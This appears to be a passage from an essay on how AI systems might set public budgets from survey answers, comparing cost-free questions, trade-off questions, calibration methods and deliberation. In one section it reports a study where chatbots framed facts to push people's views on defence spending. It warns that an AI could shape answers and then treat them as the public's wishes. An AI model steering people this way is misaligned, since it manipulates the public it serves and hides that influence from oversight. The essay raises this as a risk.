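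That is impressive, but the survey's best-known questions on spending name no tax or sacrifice. A model could predict every cost-free answer in Alderton and Birchley perfectly without having learned that one town accepts four fewer units of parks and the other only one. It might have learned this from other sources, such as local news about past budget disputes, but its accuracy on the cost-free questions wouldn't show that, so researchers have to test it on the trade-offs.

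In the European experiment on education spending, support fell from 73% on the cost-free question to between 27% and 54% when the question specified one of three payment methods. A model that predicted 73% for the cost-free question and 65% for each of the others would get a perfect score on a test of only the cost-free question, but would overestimate support under the payment methods by 11 to 38 percentage points. Researchers testing a model on both kinds of question would need unpublished results, because its training data may include older experiments.

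Toubia and colleagues' dataset allows a test somewhat closer to this. They asked 2,058 Americans about 500 questions over four rounds, which took almost two and a half hours per person on average. The questions included 40 decisions about whether to buy a product at a randomly chosen price. Participants made these decisions twice, so researchers can compare how often a simulation matches a person's choices with how often the person repeats them. Across 17 groups of tasks, including the purchases, people's first and second answers agreed about 82% of the time.

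A model that predicted these purchases well might still predict support for public spending poorly. Shoppers who refuse a product keep their money, whereas taxpayers who vote against a nursery programme may still have to pay for it. People also care who else pays for a public programme and who benefits from it, which hardly matters when they buy a kettle.

Simulated respondents may also be too generous. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) gave three language models the characteristics of American voters and compared their answers to ten questions with those of 5,441 real respondents. The models leaned towards answers that sound socially acceptable. One question asked whether the government should spend more, less or the same to help people pay for health insurance, without naming a cost, and the researchers classed "increase"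 as the socially desirable answer. If the models' lean affects that question too, it would add to the exaggerated support that real people already express when a question leaves out the cost. Rewording the questions in the third person and more neutral language brought two of the three models closer to the real answers, but most of the improvements did not hold reliably across questions.

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, conclude that predictions can make surveys more precise but cannot replace them. They used real answers from a smaller survey to correct predictions for a very large population file. Across 83 opinion and health questions, conventional statistical predictors improved the precision of estimated averages about as much as adding 7% to 12% more respondents would, while language models helped less.

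### The case for using cost-free answers to steer

None of these projects turned cost-free answers into a budget and compared it with the budget that the same public would choose under a limit. Researchers could do this by randomly assigning people to three groups. One group would answer cost-free questions, and another would choose between balanced budgets. The researchers would build a budget from each group's answers, and the third group would vote on these two and the current budget without knowing where they came from. If the budget built from cost-free answers did about as well in the vote as the other, asking people to choose between balanced budgets would not be worth the extra effort. Barnes and colleagues did a version of the third group's test when they compared their British budget with the current one.

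Until someone runs the full test, the strictest position is that an AI system should ignore cost-free answers when it divides up money. The example of the two towns supports this position, since no amount of cost-free polling would tell them apart.

However, the example assumes that people answer literally and want more of anything that is free. Wlezien's research on American opinion suggests that people often judge spending relative to what the government already does, and perhaps with some limit in mind. If residents answered this way at a 50/50 split, Alderton's would say that the town spends too little on health and too much on parks, while Birchley's would say "about right" to both. A system could then move five units from parks to health in Alderton and ask again. After six rounds it would reach 80/20, where residents would say "about right", without needing the value of k, which was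 4.

This is the best argument for using cost-free answers to choose a direction. Small steps also limit the harm from a mistake, because the system can reverse them after the next poll. But the method only works if people answer as though the total were fixed, and many clearly don't. A system that moved money towards all 24 areas where YouGov found majorities for more federal spending would have to take that money from somewhere, and no area had a majority for cuts. The method is also slow. If Alderton sets its budget once a year, six steps take six years, and people's wishes may change in that time.

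Cost-free answers might also set an upper limit on support for any version of a programme, because anyone who would support it at a cost should also support it for free. If only 20% of people want more of something when it is free, a system could rule it out without paying to ask trade-off questions about it.

This reasoning fails when people imagine a cost the question didn't mention, as some seem to have done with fuel taxes and foreign aid. The ceiling is reliable only if people are told plainly that the programme would cost nobody anything, and ordinary polls don't tell them that.

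Limits on cuts have a different weakness. A system could treat widespread opposition to cutting pensions as an instruction to protect them. But if people oppose cuts to nearly everything and the system protects all of it, it can't balance the budget when tax revenue falls. It would then need answers to a trade-off question about which protections people would drop first.

### Adding a smaller set of trade-off answers

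A third approach is to collect cost-free answers from many people and trade-off answers from only a few, because trade-off surveys are long and tiring. Forty areas of spending make 780 possible pairs, but 39 exchange rates are enough if people's preferences are consistent. For example, if people would give up four units of parks for one of health, and two units of roads for one of parks, they should give up eight units of roads for one of health. Researchers can use cost-free answers to decide which pairs matter most, then ask a few extra questions to check that the rates are consistent.

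Whether Bremer and Bürgisser's respondents thought it was worse to cut childcare or pensions depended on what the money would pay for. No single set of exchange rates can describe such preferences, so a system that chained exchange rates together would sometimes get the answer wrong.

Wei and Zhu's correction method suggests how to combine the two kinds of answer, although they did not use it for this purpose. Suppose that 10,000 people say whether they want more nursery places with no cost named, and 70% say yes. An earlier survey found that 60% of people who say yes to that question still say yes when it names a tax, as do 10% of those who say no. The predicted support for the tax version is

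0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%

Another 1,000 people answer both questions. Of these, 72% say yes to the cost-free question, so the same calculation predicts that 46% will support the tax version, but only 42% do. Because the prediction is 4 points too high for this group, the researchers subtract 4 points from the 45% and estimate that 41% of the whole public supports the tax version.

If supporters and opponents of the cost-free version differ as much as in this example, adding the 10,000 cost-free answers makes the estimate about as precise as one from 1,240 people who answered the tax question, without any more difficult interviews. But that gain is small for 10,000 answers, and without the 1,000 trade-off answers nobody would have noticed the 4-point error. The method also can't correct for a badly worded tax question, because it treats the answers to that question as the truth.

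Because the 1,000 people have to answer both questions, some will adjust the second answer to fit the first. To reduce this, the researchers could ask the questions weeks apart, or put the cost-free question at the start of a long survey and the tax question at the end.

### Should representatives or public discussion decide?

Other people would give surveys a smaller role, whichever kind of question is used, because elected councillors see the whole budget, can bargain over it and can lose their seats if voters dislike the result. Hausman, the critic of contingent valuation, took a similar view. An AI system could still work out what each option would cost and leave the choice to the council.

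The Dutch experiments on municipal politicians showed that representatives have weaknesses of their own. Hansen's work suggests that the budget would also depend on which institution decided.

As a middle course, ordinary people can hear about costs and listen to one another before they choose. *Collective Constitutional AI* suggests that this kind of deliberation could make public input more reflective, and says that choosing between conflicting principles "will need much more human input and care". Freedman and colleagues similarly say that patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff should all help decide the priorities in a real kidney exchange, and that those making the judgments should have access to expert advice. Both groups had shown that a system could learn from ordinary people's choices, but they did not want it to use those choices unchanged.

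Discussion can also push people towards an answer, especially if the AI system is running it. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 336 Americans how much the country should increase or decrease defence spending, on a scale that didn't mention cost. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots and rated defence spending again. All three chatbots gave accurate facts, but one framed them to favour lower spending, one to favour higher spending, and one neutrally.

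People who had talked to the chatbot that argued for less spending wanted less spending than those who had talked to the neutral one, and people who had talked to the chatbot that argued for more spending wanted more. To persuade people, the chatbot that argued for less spending stressed moving money to areas such as education and health care, which reminded them of an opportunity cost. But a third of the conservatives who talked to it resisted and held more firmly to their original position, as did over half of the liberals who talked to the chatbot that argued for more spending.

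The study was exploratory and covered one topic, and 178 of the 514 people recruited did not finish or qualify. It still points to a risk that a paper questionnaire doesn't have. An AI system that discusses the budget with the public and then divides the money can shift people's answers and afterwards treat them as the public's own wishes. Keeping the two jobs separate and publishing what the system tells people would make this easier to detect.

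### Are preferences the right target?

A deeper objection is that a system shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences at all, even if it could measure them perfectly. People don't want every preference to count. When Freedman and colleagues asked which characteristics a kidney policy should use and which it should ignore, most participants did not accept race as a reason to give one patient priority. A system that learned only from people's choices, without first asking which characteristics to ignore, could pick up a prejudice that the same people would reject if it were stated as a rule.

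People may also hold more than one set of preferences. The participants in the food charity project each built two models of their own views, one trained on their choices between pairs of organisations and one based on scores they wrote down for each factor. A member of staff found that comparing pairs made her think about daily problems such as travel time, while her written rules favoured poorer areas. She kept the model trained on her choices because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Another participant kept his written rules, although they predicted his choices with only 76% accuracy, compared with 90% for the trained model. He believed that policy should come from principles and not from case-by-case decisions.

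His goal for the system was therefore not to predict choices accurately. On this view, an AI system that allocates public money should follow standards that people can justify to one another, such as helping those in greatest need first. Preferences should decide only what those standards leave open. This would rule out some popular but unfair allocations.

Standards can conflict just as preferences do, though. A food charity could reasonably adopt both "help the poorest neighbourhoods" and "don't waste volunteers' time", but someone would still have to decide how many extra minutes a volunteer should drive to reach a neighbourhood that is slightly poorer than the nearest one.
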